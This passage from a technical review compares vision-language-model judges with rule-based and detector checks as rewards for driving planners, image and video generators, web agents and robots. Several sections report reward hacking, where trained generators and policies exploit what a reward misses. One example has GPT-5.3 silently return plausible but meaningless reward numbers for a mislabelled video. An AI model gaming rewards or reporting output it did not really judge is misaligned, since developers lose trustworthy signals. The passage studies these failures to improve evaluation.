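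Comfort fell sharply with every reward, and it fell most with the one that gave the best driving score. PDMS can probably stay high despite this because almost every path passes its comfort test. Only 0.14% of the paths that Zhu and colleagues evaluated on NAVSIM failed it. A planner can therefore drive much more roughly before its reward changes.

### Choosing among four paths

Selection is usually the least demanding use of a score, but it was where DriveReward helped least. Chen and colleagues had a driving model called AdaThinkDrive produce four paths for each scene and used DriveReward to choose one:

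| Choice of path | PDMS | No collisions | On the road | Time to collision | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single path, no selection | 90.3 | 98.4 | 97.8 | 95.2 | 84.4 |
| DriveReward's choice | 90.5 | 98.0 | 97.5 | 94.1 | 87.1 |
| Best of the four by rule-based PDMS | 93.0 | 99.1 | 98.8 | 97.2 | 87.9 |

DriveReward raised the total score by 0.2 points, out of a possible gain of 2.7. It achieved about three quarters of the possible gain in progress, but the paths it chose were slightly less safe than a path taken without any selection. The total score alone does not show these two effects separately.

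The likely reason is that AdaThinkDrive rarely makes serious mistakes. About 22 of every 1,000 paths it plans leave the road. If DriveReward were right 81% of the time about both safe and unsafe paths, it would catch 18 of those 22 but also reject about 184 safe ones. Most of DriveReward's warnings would be false, and acting on them would often mean giving up a good path for a worse one.

Selection can work better when the candidates differ more. *From Representational Complementarity to Dual Systems* (Ang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a planner that used a VLM's features with one that used an ordinary vision network. The VLM planner did relatively better in complicated scenes with a lot of interaction, and the other did relatively better in simple scenes where geometry mattered most. Always choosing the better of their two paths would have raised PDMS from the VLM planner's 90.8 to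 93.6. A learned scorer that could also choose from some blends of the two paths reached 92.1, achieving almost half of that gain.

### How independent the score is

DriveReward learned to score collisions, road edges and progress from labels computed by NAVSIM's rules, so on these subscores it imitates the rules. It is unlikely to correct their errors, and its agreement with them is not independent evidence that either is right.

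The labels for command following also come from a rule, which needs the human driver's path. A developer who has that path can compute the label with a simple distance calculation, without a VLM. Because the combined reward added command following and legality together, the experiment can't show how much of the small improvement required a VLM. Adding the command rule alone would have been a useful control.

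Legality is the only score whose labels came from a VLM. Qwen3.5-35B, a larger model, assigned them from images marked with the candidate path and any collision or departure from the road. DriveReward's 97.6% on legality therefore measures agreement with another VLM. If Qwen3.5 overlooks a distant red light, DriveReward can learn the same mistake, and the test would count it as correct.

The experiments also don't test the main practical argument for DriveReward, which is that rule-based scores inherit a detector's errors. NAVSIM's rules use annotations, so DriveReward was compared with rules that had nearly perfect information. On ordinary dashcam video, a developer would have to run a detector first, and the rules would do worse. The VLM might then match or beat them.

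### Other ways to divide the work

Several driving systems use a VLM as a critic and keep the geometric information. *MindDrive* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) combines camera images and laser scans into an overhead representation of the scene, predicts how the scene would change for each candidate path, and gives the result to a small VLM, whose output supplies scores for safety, comfort and efficiency. On difficult scenes, adding the VLM raised the first-stage EPDMS from 68.2 to 72.7, mainly because the chosen paths left the road less often and kept safer distances. This supports using a VLM to help select paths, but the VLM had much richer spatial information than DriveReward's single image, and the measure of success was again the rule-based score.

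A VLM can also help with training without supplying any of the reward. *Unleashing VLA Potentials in Autonomous Driving via Explicit Learning from Failures* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) addresses scenes so difficult that every path a planner tries scores zero, so the scores don't show the planner how to improve. A VLM compares the failed path with the human driver's and writes a report on what went wrong and how to correct it. The planner tries again with the report, and the rules score the new path. If it beats all the original attempts, it joins the training data. A mistaken report may waste an attempt, but it can't give a bad path a high reward, because only the rules determine the score.

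## Generated images, generated video and computer screens

Public driving datasets include accurate boxes and maps, but a rule for scoring a generated image has to start from a detector's output. In tests on generated images, detector-based scores reject many correct images, while VLMs accept many wrong ones. Similarly, on computer tasks, programmatic checks miss many real successes, while VLM judges accept more failures.

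### Checking a picture with a detector

The best-known detector-based test is *GenEval* (2023), which measures how well image generators follow short prompts. Its 553 prompts ask for one or two objects, a colour, a number from two to four, or a position such as "left of". The check has four parts:

1. A detector trained on COCO, a large collection of labelled photographs, draws a box around each object it recognises.
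2. A program checks that the requested objects are present in the right number.
3. For colours, the program masks the background inside the box, and CLIP picks the colour.
4. For positions, the program compares the coordinates of the two boxes.

An engineer can inspect every step, but the rules are rigid. For example, a correct picture of a suitcase under a table would probably fail the position rule, because the rule limits how much the two objects' boxes can overlap, and in this picture they overlap heavily.

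The detector also becomes less reliable as image generators change. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, collected 23,226 human judgments of images from eight generators and compared them with GenEval's verdicts. The table gives the percentage of images that each method accepted for seven of the generators, with the oldest models first:

| Image generator | GenEval | People |
|---|---|---|
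| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Flux.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| Bagel | 78.8 | 87.7 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

The two scores differ by about 3 points or less for the two oldest models and by 17.7 points for Gemini. GenEval also scores Bagel 3.4 points above Gemini, while people scored it 5.4 points below. Papers on image generation often report improvements of only 2 or 3 points, so errors of this size can easily change which model looks best.

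GenEval's rules and detector stayed the same while the images they scored changed. Dining tables in COCO photographs usually appear from above, with chairs or people around them. When Bagel generated a dining table that didn't fit this pattern, the detector labelled it a bench and the image failed. This supports DriveReward's argument that rules inherit their detector's errors. It also suggests that a detector validated on one generation of images may need to be tested again on the next generation.

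The small differences for older models are also weaker evidence of GenEval's accuracy than they seem. When GenEval was released, its results matched human judgments on 83% of individual images, so wrong acceptances and wrong rejections probably cancelled out in the totals.

### Checking a picture with questions

A VLM can replace the detector by answering questions about the picture. *TIFA* (2023) introduced one version. A language model turns the prompt into questions with expected answers, a VLM answers them, and the score is the share of answers that match. A later method, VQAScore, has the VLM answer only whether the image shows the whole prompt and uses the probability of "yes" as the score.

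Kamath and colleagues combined the two ideas in Soft-TIFA. It asks one question for each object, attribute, count or relation in the prompt and averages the probabilities of the correct answers. Suppose the prompt is "three pink pigs" and the picture shows four. The VLM might give a probability of 0.95 to the pigs, 0.90 to the colour and 0.02 to the count. TIFA would score the picture 0.67, because two of three answers match. The ordinary average of the probabilities is 0.62. Soft-TIFA can also use the geometric mean, which falls sharply if any one value is low:

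(0.95 × 0.90 × 0.02)^(1/3) = 0.26

The geometric mean is better for deciding whether the whole picture is correct. On GenEval 2, a harder set of 800 prompts, it separated correct from incorrect images with an AUROC of 0.945, compared with 0.924 for VQAScore and 0.916 for TIFA. All three methods used the same 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL.

VLM-based scores can drift as well. Kamath and colleagues tested three generations of Qwen models and found that VQAScore became less accurate on images from generators released after the VLM. Soft-TIFA was less affected, perhaps because a question about one object or colour is easier to answer when the kind of image is unfamiliar.

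A score can have a good AUROC and still overstate the success rate. People accepted 31.0% of Gemini's images on GenEval 2, but its average Soft-TIFA score was 44.6%. The scores were too high for all eight generators, but they mostly ranked the generators correctly.

### Detector and VLM on the same pictures

Bhatnagar (2026), in *How Many Samples Is RL Worth?*, compared both kinds of judge with people on the same images. The images came from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and from a version of it trained by reinforcement learning on GenEval's detector-based score. For each of 398 new prompts, the original model produced 16 images and a VLM chose one, while the trained model produced a single image. People labelled the chosen image and the trained model's image for each prompt, 796 in total, without knowing which model had made them.

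The VLM judge was Qwen3-VL-8B, which answered separate questions about each image. The detector judge applied GenEval's rules to boxes from a newer detector. Bhatnagar's percentages imply these totals:

| Images, according to people | Number | Accepted by the VLM | Accepted by the detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, correct | 280 | 266 | 221 |
| Original model, wrong | 118 | 41 | 16 |
| Trained model, correct | 302 | 287 | 271 |
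| Trained model, wrong | 96 | 18 | 9 |

The VLM recognised 95% of the correct images from either model, but accepted 35% of the original model's wrong images, compared with 19% of the trained model's. Bhatnagar attributes the difference to the selection step. Another VLM had preferred each of the original model's images to 15 others, so the wrong ones tended to contain mistakes that VLMs overlook. Two further VLM judges, one from a different model family and one four times as large, accepted the wrong images in the same way. Choosing images with one VLM and checking them with another therefore provides less protection against mistakes than it appears to.

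The detector's errors also depended on which model made the image. It accepted 90% of the trained model's correct images but 79% of the original model's. The trained model had learned to satisfy a judge of this kind, which may make its correct images easier for a detector to recognise. Most of the difference came from prompts with colours, where the judge and the training reward used the same CLIP classifier. Replacing the classifier did not remove the difference, so the shared classifier can't be the whole cause.

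These errors were large enough to change the conclusion. People judged the chosen images correct 5.5 percentage points less often than the trained model's images. The gap was 10.8 points when the detector judged them, but the chosen images were 0.5 points ahead when the VLM did. Accepting an image only if both the detector and the VLM passed it reduced the share of wrong images accepted to 11% and 7% for the two models, but it also rejected 22% and 13% of the correct ones.

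VLMs were still useful for choosing images. A single image from the original model was correct for 41.2% of prompts, according to the two judges' combined verdict. Using the VLM to choose the best of 16 images raised this to 58.8%, about half the gain possible with a perfect choice, which would have reached 75.6%. On prompts with objects that GenEval's detector could recognize, 46.0% of the images chosen with the VLM were correct, compared with 43.2% of those chosen with GenEval's own score.

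### What an agreement figure measures

Some studies report much higher agreement between VLM judges and people, but the figures are for different tasks. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) tests image generators on 801 difficult prompts, such as 23 dice that add up to 131, or a compass on a boat with its needle pointing towards the setting sun. In a validation study, 41 people answered 365 questions about images from five generators, with three people answering each question. The automatic verdict matched the majority on 348 questions (95.3%).

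For questions that depend on precise evidence, the method behind that figure has Gemini 2.5 Flash draw boxes or lines on the image, such as a box around each die or a line that extends the compass needle. Gemini then checks whether they are in the right place and redraws them if necessary. Finally, a program counts the boxes, adds up the numbers or tests whether the line crosses the sun.

Hu and colleagues tested how much this procedure helps on 117 questions that needed such evidence. The VLM agreed with people on 80 of them (68.4%) when asked directly and on 107 (91.5%) with the boxes and lines. The 68.4% figure is the relevant one for a perception-free reward model. With the boxes and the program, the judge works much more like GenEval, except that a VLM does the detecting.

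The procedure also takes a lot of computation, with an average of 59.5 VLM calls per image. If the VLM can't place the boxes correctly after several attempts, the benchmark leaves the task out of the score. This happened more often with weaker generators, so their scores cover a more selective set of tasks than stronger generators' scores do.

Judges do better when they only have to rank images by overall quality. For *ImagenWorld* (Sani, Ku and colleagues, 2026), people rated images from 14 models for prompt relevance, aesthetics, coherence and visual flaws. The VLM judges' agreement with the human rankings, measured by Kendall accuracy, was as high as 0.79, which was close to the agreement between people and sometimes above it. The annotators also marked the missing objects and flawed regions that had lowered their ratings, and Sani and colleagues conclude that VLMs still fall short on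 this finer task. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), which covers images generated from several reference pictures, GPT-5's ratings of 168 images had a correlation of 0.78 with human ratings, compared with 0.80 between human raters.

A VLM's ratings on separate criteria may not be independent. *VisionQ* (2026) asked VLMs to compare the outputs of computer-vision methods on a named criterion. The best judge matched the experts' answer 68.6% of the time, compared with 32.2% by chance. Most of that agreement remained when the question was only which output was better overall. A high score for, say, fidelity to a reference image may therefore reflect a general preference for the output.

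Small judges can also depend on the order of the options. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had VLMs choose the best of several images for 300 prompts about cultural situations. A model with 4 billion parameters chose the first image in 49% of calls, compared with 28% by chance, and changed its choice on 60% of prompts when the images were reordered. Its choices were barely better than random. A model with 8 billion parameters had almost no such bias and did better than CLIP similarity.

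Seo also tried keeping only the choices that stayed the same after reordering. This helped with the smaller model but mostly discarded good choices with the larger one, which shows that a safeguard designed for one judge can be useless or harmful when the judge is replaced.

### When judges agree with each other

Checking whether several VLMs agree is cheaper than asking people. In *GenOlympiad*, pairs of VLM judges agreed on 96.7% to 97.6% of questions. The automatic verdict agreed with people slightly less often. All the judges used the same scoring program, which probably accounts for some of the agreement between them.

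Such agreement is weak evidence that the judges are right, because different VLMs can overlook the same mistakes, as Bhatnagar found.

In *Whose Values Are Generated?*, Lyu, Yao and colleagues (2026) compared a vote among models with human judgments of which cultural values a picture expresses, a question without a simple visual answer. For example, a teacher leaning in to listen to a student may suggest that the two are near equals. Three models proposed visible evidence for each value. Three model checkers then assessed the evidence independently, and a value counted as present if at least two of them supported it.

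On 60 images, the verdicts matched those of human reviewers 84.2% of the time. Cohen's κ, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65. However, the reviewers assessed evidence that the models had proposed, which may have steered them towards the same conclusion.

In *MDMR-Bench*, Zheng, Lin and colleagues (2026) found that VLM judges agreed with each other much more when they answered a checklist of yes/no questions than when they gave numerical scores. This agreement makes results easier to reproduce with another judge, but it can't reveal an error that all the judges share.

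### Training an image generator on a VLM's score

Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained the same image generator, Janus-Pro, on different rewards. One was a score from a fine-tuned VLM called ORM, which judges whether an image matches its prompt. Another came from an object detector, and a third, HPS, predicts which images people will like. GPT-4o then rated images from the trained models on a separate benchmark. These are the results for the version of Janus-Pro with one billion parameters:

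| Training reward | Match to the prompt | Realism | Aesthetics |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.242 | 0.355 | 0.379 |
| Detector | 0.291 | 0.410 | 0.440 |
| Predicted preference (HPS) | 0.296 | 0.452 | 0.612 |
| VLM (ORM) | 0.321 | 0.475 | 0.506 |

Used as a reward, the VLM's score improved the match to the prompt more than the detector's did. With the 7-billion-parameter version, this advantage disappeared and neither reward helped much, as the match rose from 0.434 to 0.442 with the VLM and to 0.445 with the detector.

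Training also exploited what each reward failed to measure. Images from the model trained with the HPS reward became garish. The models trained with the VLM or detector reward produced simpler, less varied scenes centred on the requested objects. Under every reward, the images often had structural defects, such as duplicated limbs, bent tennis rackets and a human body merged with a bear's head.

To find out why, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of images in which only one image had such defects. ORM gave both images the same score in 149 pairs, scored the defect-free image higher in 39 and scored the defective one higher in 14. The detector's results were nearly identical, with 143 ties. If an extra arm doesn't lower the reward, training won't discourage it.

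Part of the problem may be the question the VLM has to answer. Hong and colleagues used about 200 labelled images to find a prompt that made another VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, look specifically for unrealistic defects. With this prompt, the model preferred the image without such defects in 161 of the 202 pairs. Adding its score to ORM's during training raised realism from 0.475 to 0.560 and slightly improved the match to the prompt.

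GPT-4o is itself a VLM, so its ratings may miss some of the same defects. The automatic measures of appearance also conflict. During training on ORM's score, the model's scores on other measures of aesthetics and human preference fell, yet GPT-4o rated the finished model's images as more attractive than the original model's.

Human labels give firmer evidence that a generator can learn from a detector's score. In Bhatnagar's experiment, the model trained on GenEval's score produced a correct image on the first attempt for 92% of prompts that specified a position. For the original model, a person found a correct image among eight attempts for only 52% of these prompts. The labels cover only whether the image matched the prompt, so the trained model could still have picked up visual defects like those Hong and colleagues found.

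### Camera-controlled video

Some video generators let a user move through a scene with commands such as "forward" or "turn left". The perception-based check uses a geometry model to estimate the camera's path from the frames, then compares that path with the commands. It does not measure whether the picture flickers or degrades.

*WorldReward* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter VLM to compare two videos made from the same starting image and commands. To keep brief errors from getting lost in a long video, the method divides the videos into chunks of about four commands each. For every chunk, the model receives the starting image, a grid of frames, and the first and last frames of each camera movement, and judges which video followed the commands better and which looks better. The method then combines the chunk-level judgments by vote.

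The researchers tested it on 760 pairs of videos. Three people compared each pair on three criteria, with ties allowed. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which each judge gave the same answer as the majority:

| Judge | Following commands | Appearance | Motion |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorldReward | 77.6 | 81.3 | 73.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.2 | 79.9 | 69.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.8 | 80.1 | 60.8 |
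| Geometry model (DepthAnything3) | 70.5 | – | – |
| Geometry model (WorldMirror) | 68.6 | – | – |
| WorldReward's VLM before fine-tuning | 48.4 | 48.3 | 43.8 |

WorldReward and GPT-5.5 thus beat the geometry models at their own task, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and the VLM before fine-tuning did not. These are averages, and the results varied widely between visual styles. On game and anime scenes, DepthAnything3 agreed with people more often than GPT-5.5 did (75.8% to 71.6%). On paintings and other artistic scenes, its agreement was only 39.3%, compared with 75.4% for GPT-5.5. Like GenEval's detector, geometry models appear to fail on unfamiliar kinds of images. There were only about 60 artistic pairs, but the difference is too large to be due to chance.

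WorldReward learned from judgments by Gemini 3.1 Pro but did much better than Gemini, mainly because the training labels were corrected. Training on Gemini's labels alone gave an average agreement of 68.7%, about the same as Gemini itself. Agreement rose to 75.9% after GPT-5.5 re-examined the frames and corrected the labels, and to 77.3% after humans reviewed the corrections.

The motion column is also a limited test of whether VLMs can detect violations of physical laws. The VLMs agreed with annotators less often on motion than on appearance, but the annotators were comparing how plausible and smooth the movement was. A video can have smooth, convincing camera movement and still show water flowing uphill.

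Wang and colleagues then trained a video generator on WorldReward's scores and compared it with one whose training was identical except that it used older rewards, a geometry-based score combined with an image-quality score. On long videos with combined movements, the generator followed 19.7% of commands correctly before training, 54.8% after training with the older rewards and 56.4% after training with WorldReward, as measured by DepthAnything3.

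People compared 200 pairs of videos from the two trained generators. For following commands, 39.8% of their judgments favoured WorldReward's generator and 34.8% the other, a difference that could be due to chance. For visual quality, the split was 48.9% to 25.2%. In the examples shown, colours drifted in the later frames of videos from the generator trained on the older rewards, which scored individual frames and so did not directly measure consistency over time. The VLM therefore helped mainly by judging the look of the whole video. As a reward for camera control, it worked about as well as the geometric score.

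### Screenshots and programmatic checks

A programmatic check reads the record that a computer task leaves, such as a database entry, or compares the agent's answer with a stored one. A VLM judge instead gets screenshots, usually with a log of the agent's actions.

Programmatic checks can be too strict. If the stored answer is "$25.00" and the agent replies "twenty-five dollars", a simple text comparison marks a success as a failure. A check may also reject a correct result because the agent reached it by a route the designer did not expect. VLM judges can handle such variation, but a screenshot may not show everything they need. A completed form looks much the same whether or not the agent submitted it, and a confirmation message doesn't show whether the agent also deleted something else.

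In *AgentRewardBench*, Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues (2025) measured how often automatic evaluators report false successes and how often they miss real ones. Experts reviewed 1,302 attempts by web agents at tasks from five benchmarks, and the researchers compared the experts' verdicts with those of the benchmarks' own programmatic checks and of 12 judges based on language models or VLMs. The programmatic checks were right in 83.8% of the cases they marked as successes, but they detected only 55.9% of the real successes. GPT-4o, given the final screenshot and the agent's actions, was right in 68.1% of the cases it marked as successes and detected 80.3% of the real ones.

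For every 100 real successes, the programmatic checks would accept 56 along with about 11 failures, and GPT-4o would accept 80 along with about 38 failures. The checks therefore make agents look less capable than they are, while GPT-4o makes them look more capable because the roughly 38 failures it accepts outnumber the 20 successes it misses.

When GPT-4o was given a text description of the page's structure instead of a screenshot, its precision was 69.8% and its recall 83.1%, so the screenshot was not essential to its performance. No judge in the study had a precision above 70%. Newer models read images far more reliably than GPT-4o, so current judges probably accept fewer failures.

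Which error matters more depends on the use. A developer comparing agents may prefer a VLM judge if the programmatic check would penalise an agent for phrasing its answers differently. The programmatic check is safer for choosing training examples, where accepting a failure does more harm than missing a success.

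## Remedies: separate description, explicit geometry, more views and failure data

VLM judges often give high scores to failures that look like successes. Developers have tried to correct this by changing the order in which the model receives information, adding geometry or camera views, tracking objects separately, and training on real failures. Most of these changes help, but some bring back the explicit perception that a VLM reward is supposed to avoid.

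### Describing the video before reading the instruction

A judge may accept an instruction's description of a video even when it is wrong. Memmel and colleagues gave GPT-5.3 a video of a robot folding a shirt, said that the robot was "unfolding the shirt", and asked for a reward at every moment. The model did not point out the mismatch. It wrote a short program that measured how much the pixels changed between frames and rescaled the results to between 0 and 1, so the reward was highest when the robot moved most.

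The researchers attribute this to confirmation bias and suggest that training on human feedback makes models less likely to contradict a user. The example is weak evidence for that explanation, because the program would have produced the same rewards with the correct instruction. But it does show that a model can return plausible numbers without judging the task.

Their method, Describe and Assess (D&A), hides the instruction while the model describes the video:

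1. The VLM receives the video and the instruction, and lists the objects in the scene, including irrelevant ones.
2. In a separate query, it receives the video and the list but not the instruction. It describes the first and last frames, then every sampled frame, including the distances between the robot and the objects.
3. In a third query, it receives the instruction and the description but no images. It writes down what the scene would look like if the task were complete, then scores each frame from 0% to 100% against that criterion.

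Under the last prompt, the model must not substitute one object for another that could play the same role. The prompt also includes a note that progress can fall.

In one example, a robot had to measure exactly 16 g of coffee beans but stopped pouring at 14.8 g. The model's final score was 92%, about the fraction poured. In another, a robot touched a light switch without turning on the bulb. The score rose to 30% during contact and ended at 0%. The coffee score is a sensible measure of progress, but a policy trained on it could earn most of the reward while always stopping short.

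D&A needs no detector, coordinates or robot training data, so it is still perception-free. But it also produces a written description that an engineer can check, unlike a method that outputs only a score.

### Object lists and success criteria

Memmel and colleagues tested D&A on 54 new recordings of a two-armed robot, half successes and half failures. The 14 tasks included building a tower of five blocks and pressing the enter key. With Gemini 3 Flash, D&A's rank agreement (Kendall's τ) was 0.67, compared with 0.56 for Robometer and 0.27 for GVL. The same Gemini model with a plain prompt reached 0.44, so a good part of D&A's score comes from its procedure. With GPT-6 Astra, D&A reached 0.79.

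D&A's developers built this benchmark, and it is small. On RBM-EVAL-OOD, which Robometer's developers built, D&A scored 0.714 with GPT-6 Astra, compared with 0.648 for Robometer. On RoboRewardBench, D&A's average error was 0.63 grades, no better than GPT-5.5's with a plain prompt and the highest reasoning effort.

The researchers also removed parts of the method and measured τ on RBM-EVAL-OOD, using Gemini 3.7 Flash:

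| Separate description | Object list | Success criterion | τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | 0.486 |
| No | No | Yes | 0.561 |
| Yes | No | No | 0.343 |
| Yes | No | Yes | 0.457 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 0.546 |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.626 |

Hiding the instruction without providing the object list hurts performance, because the model has to describe the video without being told which details matter. It may write "a book with an orange spine" when the instruction gives a title, and the final query doesn't include the video, so the model can't match the two. The object list raises τ by about 0.2 with or without a success criterion. A developer who wants to make only one easy change could ask for a success criterion, which raised τ by 0.075 over the plain prompt.

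The improvement does not seem to come from extra computation. When the researchers lowered the reasoning effort from medium to low, D&A's τ rose for three of four Gemini models and fell slightly for the fourth.

### The fruit trial, the cost and the limits

In the robot trial, an arm had to put the fruit, a banana, in a bowl. The starting policy kept picking up an ice cream cone instead and succeeded 10% of the time. D&A gave the attempts with the cone a reward of zero. After about 90 minutes of training on D&A's rewards, the policy succeeded every time. TOPReward gave high rewards for both objects, and the policy trained on it succeeded 5% of the time.

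Training eliminated this kind of wrong-object failure here, whereas it became more common in the CriticHack experiment. But a banana and an ice cream cone differ in name and appearance, while CriticHack's drawers differed mainly in position. A description that mentions only "the drawer" would lose that distinction, so the drawer task would be a harder test for D&A.

In two other trials, policies that learned from recordings of mixed quality had success rates 15 and 45 percentage points higher with D&A's scores than with those of the other reward models tested.

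The written assessment can also help without a reward. Memmel and colleagues had a language model write robot plans as code and retry after failures. With a record of its earlier plans and their outcomes, the model solved 40.6% of 500 simulated starting situations. When it also had D&A's explanations of what had gone wrong, the model solved 51.4%.

Each evaluation took 24 to 58 seconds and cost 1.5 to 6 cents, depending on the Gemini model. At Gemini 3.5 Flash's speed and price, scoring the 5,040 attempts in one CriticHack training run would cost about $200 and take 36 hours if done one at a time. D&A also describes the whole video before scoring any of it, so it can't monitor a robot live.

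The method's main limit is that the description is the final query's only information about the scene, and Memmel and colleagues acknowledge that precise spatial relationships and distances are hard to put into words. A wrong description also leads to a wrong score. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 had not been given the task when it described the hovering toy monkey as placed on the towel, so hiding the instruction would not have prevented that error.

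### Geometry as a training target and as an input

If VLMs fail because they lose depth information, developers can try to teach them geometry directly. Chen and colleagues did this when training DriveReward. The model produces extra feature vectors, and a small network called an adapter converts them into the format used by VGGT, a pretrained network that recovers three-dimensional structure from images. Training reduces the squared distance between the converted vectors and VGGT's own. This requires no 3D annotations, and the finished model still scores ordinary images.

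The researchers retrained the model without the adapter, and also without its written reasoning or its earlier training on general driving questions. The first four columns show the percentage of correct judgments:

| Version | Collisions | On the road | Command | Legality | Average progress error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 80.6 | 81.2 | 99.9 | 97.6 | 0.231 |
| No geometry adapter | 79.0 | 80.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 | 0.252 |
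| No driving pretraining | 80.5 | 81.1 | 99.8 | 97.5 | 0.236 |
| No written reasoning | 71.3 | 73.6 | 100.0 | – | 0.416 |

On the 5,000 test examples, the adapter corrected a net 77 collision judgments and 18 judgments about staying on the road, though the second gain is small enough to be chance. Written reasoning improved collision judgments about six times as much as the adapter did.

Dan found that two open VLMs failed to use position information they already contained. If DriveReward's base model is similar, better geometric features would help less than better use of the features it already has.

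Tu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *AnyviewMeter*, instead supplied the geometry of the cameras as an input to Robometer. For each visual token, the model receives the ray from the camera through that part of the image. If the camera is at point c and the ray has direction d, the input is d together with the cross product m = c × d. These six numbers identify a line in space. Two rays can meet, and so show the same point, only if

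d₁ · m₂ + m₁ · d₂ = 0

For example, suppose camera 1 is at (0, 0, 0) and its ray points along (1, 0, 0), so m₁ is zero. Camera 2 is at (2, −3, 0) and its ray points along (0, 1, 0), so m₂ is (0, 0, 2). The sum is 0, and the rays meet at (2, 0, 0). If camera 2 moves up by one unit, m₂ becomes (−1, 0, 2) and the sum becomes −1. The second ray then passes above the first, so the two image patches can't show the same point. A sum of zero doesn't prove that the patches show the same point, because parallel rays also give zero and an object may block one of the views.

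With one camera and a changed field of view, adding the rays reduced the error in predicted progress on a cube-picking task by about 21%, compared with fine-tuning on the same images alone. When the model processed images from two cameras together, errors on four simulated tasks were 41% to 69% lower than when the researchers averaged two separate predictions. On real robots, the reduction was about 21%.

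Averaging separate predictions reduced the error on two of the four simulated tasks but made little difference on the other two. On one of those, cube stacking, the fine-tuned model's error was 0.140 with one camera, 0.145 with predictions averaged over two cameras, and 0.046 with AnyviewMeter. If the arm blocks one camera's view of the stack, averaging combines that camera's worse prediction with the better one.

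These gains require calibrated cameras and training for each task. Tu and colleagues trained a separate model for each task, using 420 simulated attempts and progress labels computed mostly from the simulator's state. The method detects no objects when scoring, but it loses the main practical advantage of a VLM, which can score a new task given only a new sentence. The error figures exclude failed attempts that had no progress labels, so they are weak evidence of whether the model over-rewards failures.

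### Several cameras at once

Extra cameras can help without calibration or new training. *Robo-Dopamine* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a reward model that accepts three camera views at once and was trained on 35 million samples from real robots, simulations and videos of people. In the single-view tests on RRM-Bench-1K, Liang and colleagues had to put the same image in all three slots.

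Filling the slots with synchronised views raised Macro-F1 on rises and falls by 0.072 to 0.101 for the four versions of the model. SOLE-R1, which accepts two views, gained 0.048. With all the cameras, these models did better from a poor main view than from a good view alone, so the other cameras evidently supplied the missing evidence. Part of the gain probably comes from now using the model as its designers intended.

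General-purpose VLMs also benefited from extra views. Giving GPT-6.1 Sol all three camera views of 205 clips raised its Macro-F1 with Pair queries from 0.635 to 0.727, and its F1 on falls from 0.348 to 0.514. Querying the views jointly also beat a majority vote over the three separate views by 0.048, which suggests that the model combined evidence across the images. But with Sequence queries, the majority vote was better than the joint query for all four VLMs compared. Flora-Rewarder, which receives the views tiled into one picture, did not improve.

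Even with several cameras, the judgment depends on which one comes first. Liang and colleagues swapped the main camera on 18 clips. Compared with a rerun on identical input, the swap reduced the share of steps that received the same answer by 10 to 49 percentage points for all seven evaluators tested. Developers therefore need to keep the camera order fixed between validation and use.

Adding camera views doesn't eliminate false alarms. The best Robo-Dopamine model's F1 score on falls rose from 0.242 with one camera to 0.316 with all of them, but nearly four fifths of the falls it reported were still false.

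### Tracking subgoals with object boxes

A VLM that judges every moment separately can contradict itself when an arm blocks the view. Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Training-free Generation of Temporally Consistent Rewards from VLMs*, use the VLM only at the start of an attempt and then track the objects. Their method, T²-VLM, works as follows:

1. The VLM divides the task into subgoals, such as "the red cube is in the red bowl", and answers yes or no for each from the first image.
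2. The VLM writes code that generates positions where an object would satisfy a subgoal and positions where it would not.
3. SAM 2, a segmentation model, follows the objects through the video and draws boxes around them.
4. A particle filter combines the boxes with the earlier estimates. It keeps 100 guesses, called particles, about how complete each subgoal is, and favours those that fit the latest boxes.
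5. The reward is the change in estimated completion since the robot's last decision.

For a single subgoal, a particle that estimates completion at h gets the weight

w = h · d₀ + (1 − h) · d₁

where d₁ is the distance from the object to the nearest position that satisfies the subgoal, and d₀ the distance to the nearest one that does not. Suppose the cube is 2 pixels from a position inside the bowl and 40 pixels from one outside. A particle with h = 0.9 gets a weight of 36.2, and one with h = 0.1 gets 5.8. If these were the only two, their weighted average would be 0.79. If the arm hides the cube for a moment, the earlier estimates keep the result from changing abruptly.

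On a task of sorting cubes into bowls, Qwen2-VL-72B identified completed subgoals with 68.8% accuracy when queried at every step, and 94.6% as part of T²-VLM. On three other simulated tasks, accuracy rose by 10 to 27 percentage points. T²-VLM used 77% to 88% fewer VLM queries, but total computing time with Qwen2-VL-72B fell by only 1% to 34% because tracking also takes time. Policies trained on the resulting rewards completed about as many subgoals as those trained on the simulator's own reward.

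Most of this accuracy comes from the tracking. When the researchers replaced the VLM's initial yes/no answers with random ones, accuracy on the sorting task was still 81.7%, well above that of the VLM alone.

T²-VLM is no longer perception-free. The VLM writes the rules, but the score is calculated from object boxes, so SAM 2's mistakes affect it. A two-dimensional box also can't easily show whether a cube is resting on another or hovering above it. CriticHack's re-rendered reward depends on recorded object positions, and the evidence grounding used for generated images depends on drawn boxes. These remedies produced some of the largest accuracy gains, but each needs information that a developer could also use in a rule.

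### Training on real failures

Another option is to keep the scoring perception-free and improve the training data. Tian and colleagues note that recordings of bad robot behaviour are expensive to collect and that datasets often filter them out or withhold them. The largest collections do contain some. RoboMIND, for example, includes about 5,000 failures by human-operated robots, each labelled with its cause.

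The clearest example in RRM-Bench-1K is VLAC-Cut, the single-view specialised model with the best F1 on falls. Its training included failures, setbacks and recoveries. It raised few false alarms, reporting a fall in 7.6% of the steps where the task state rose, compared with 25% for the median specialised model. It also had the best F1 on falls in the videos with wrong objects, destinations or order, but only 0.229.

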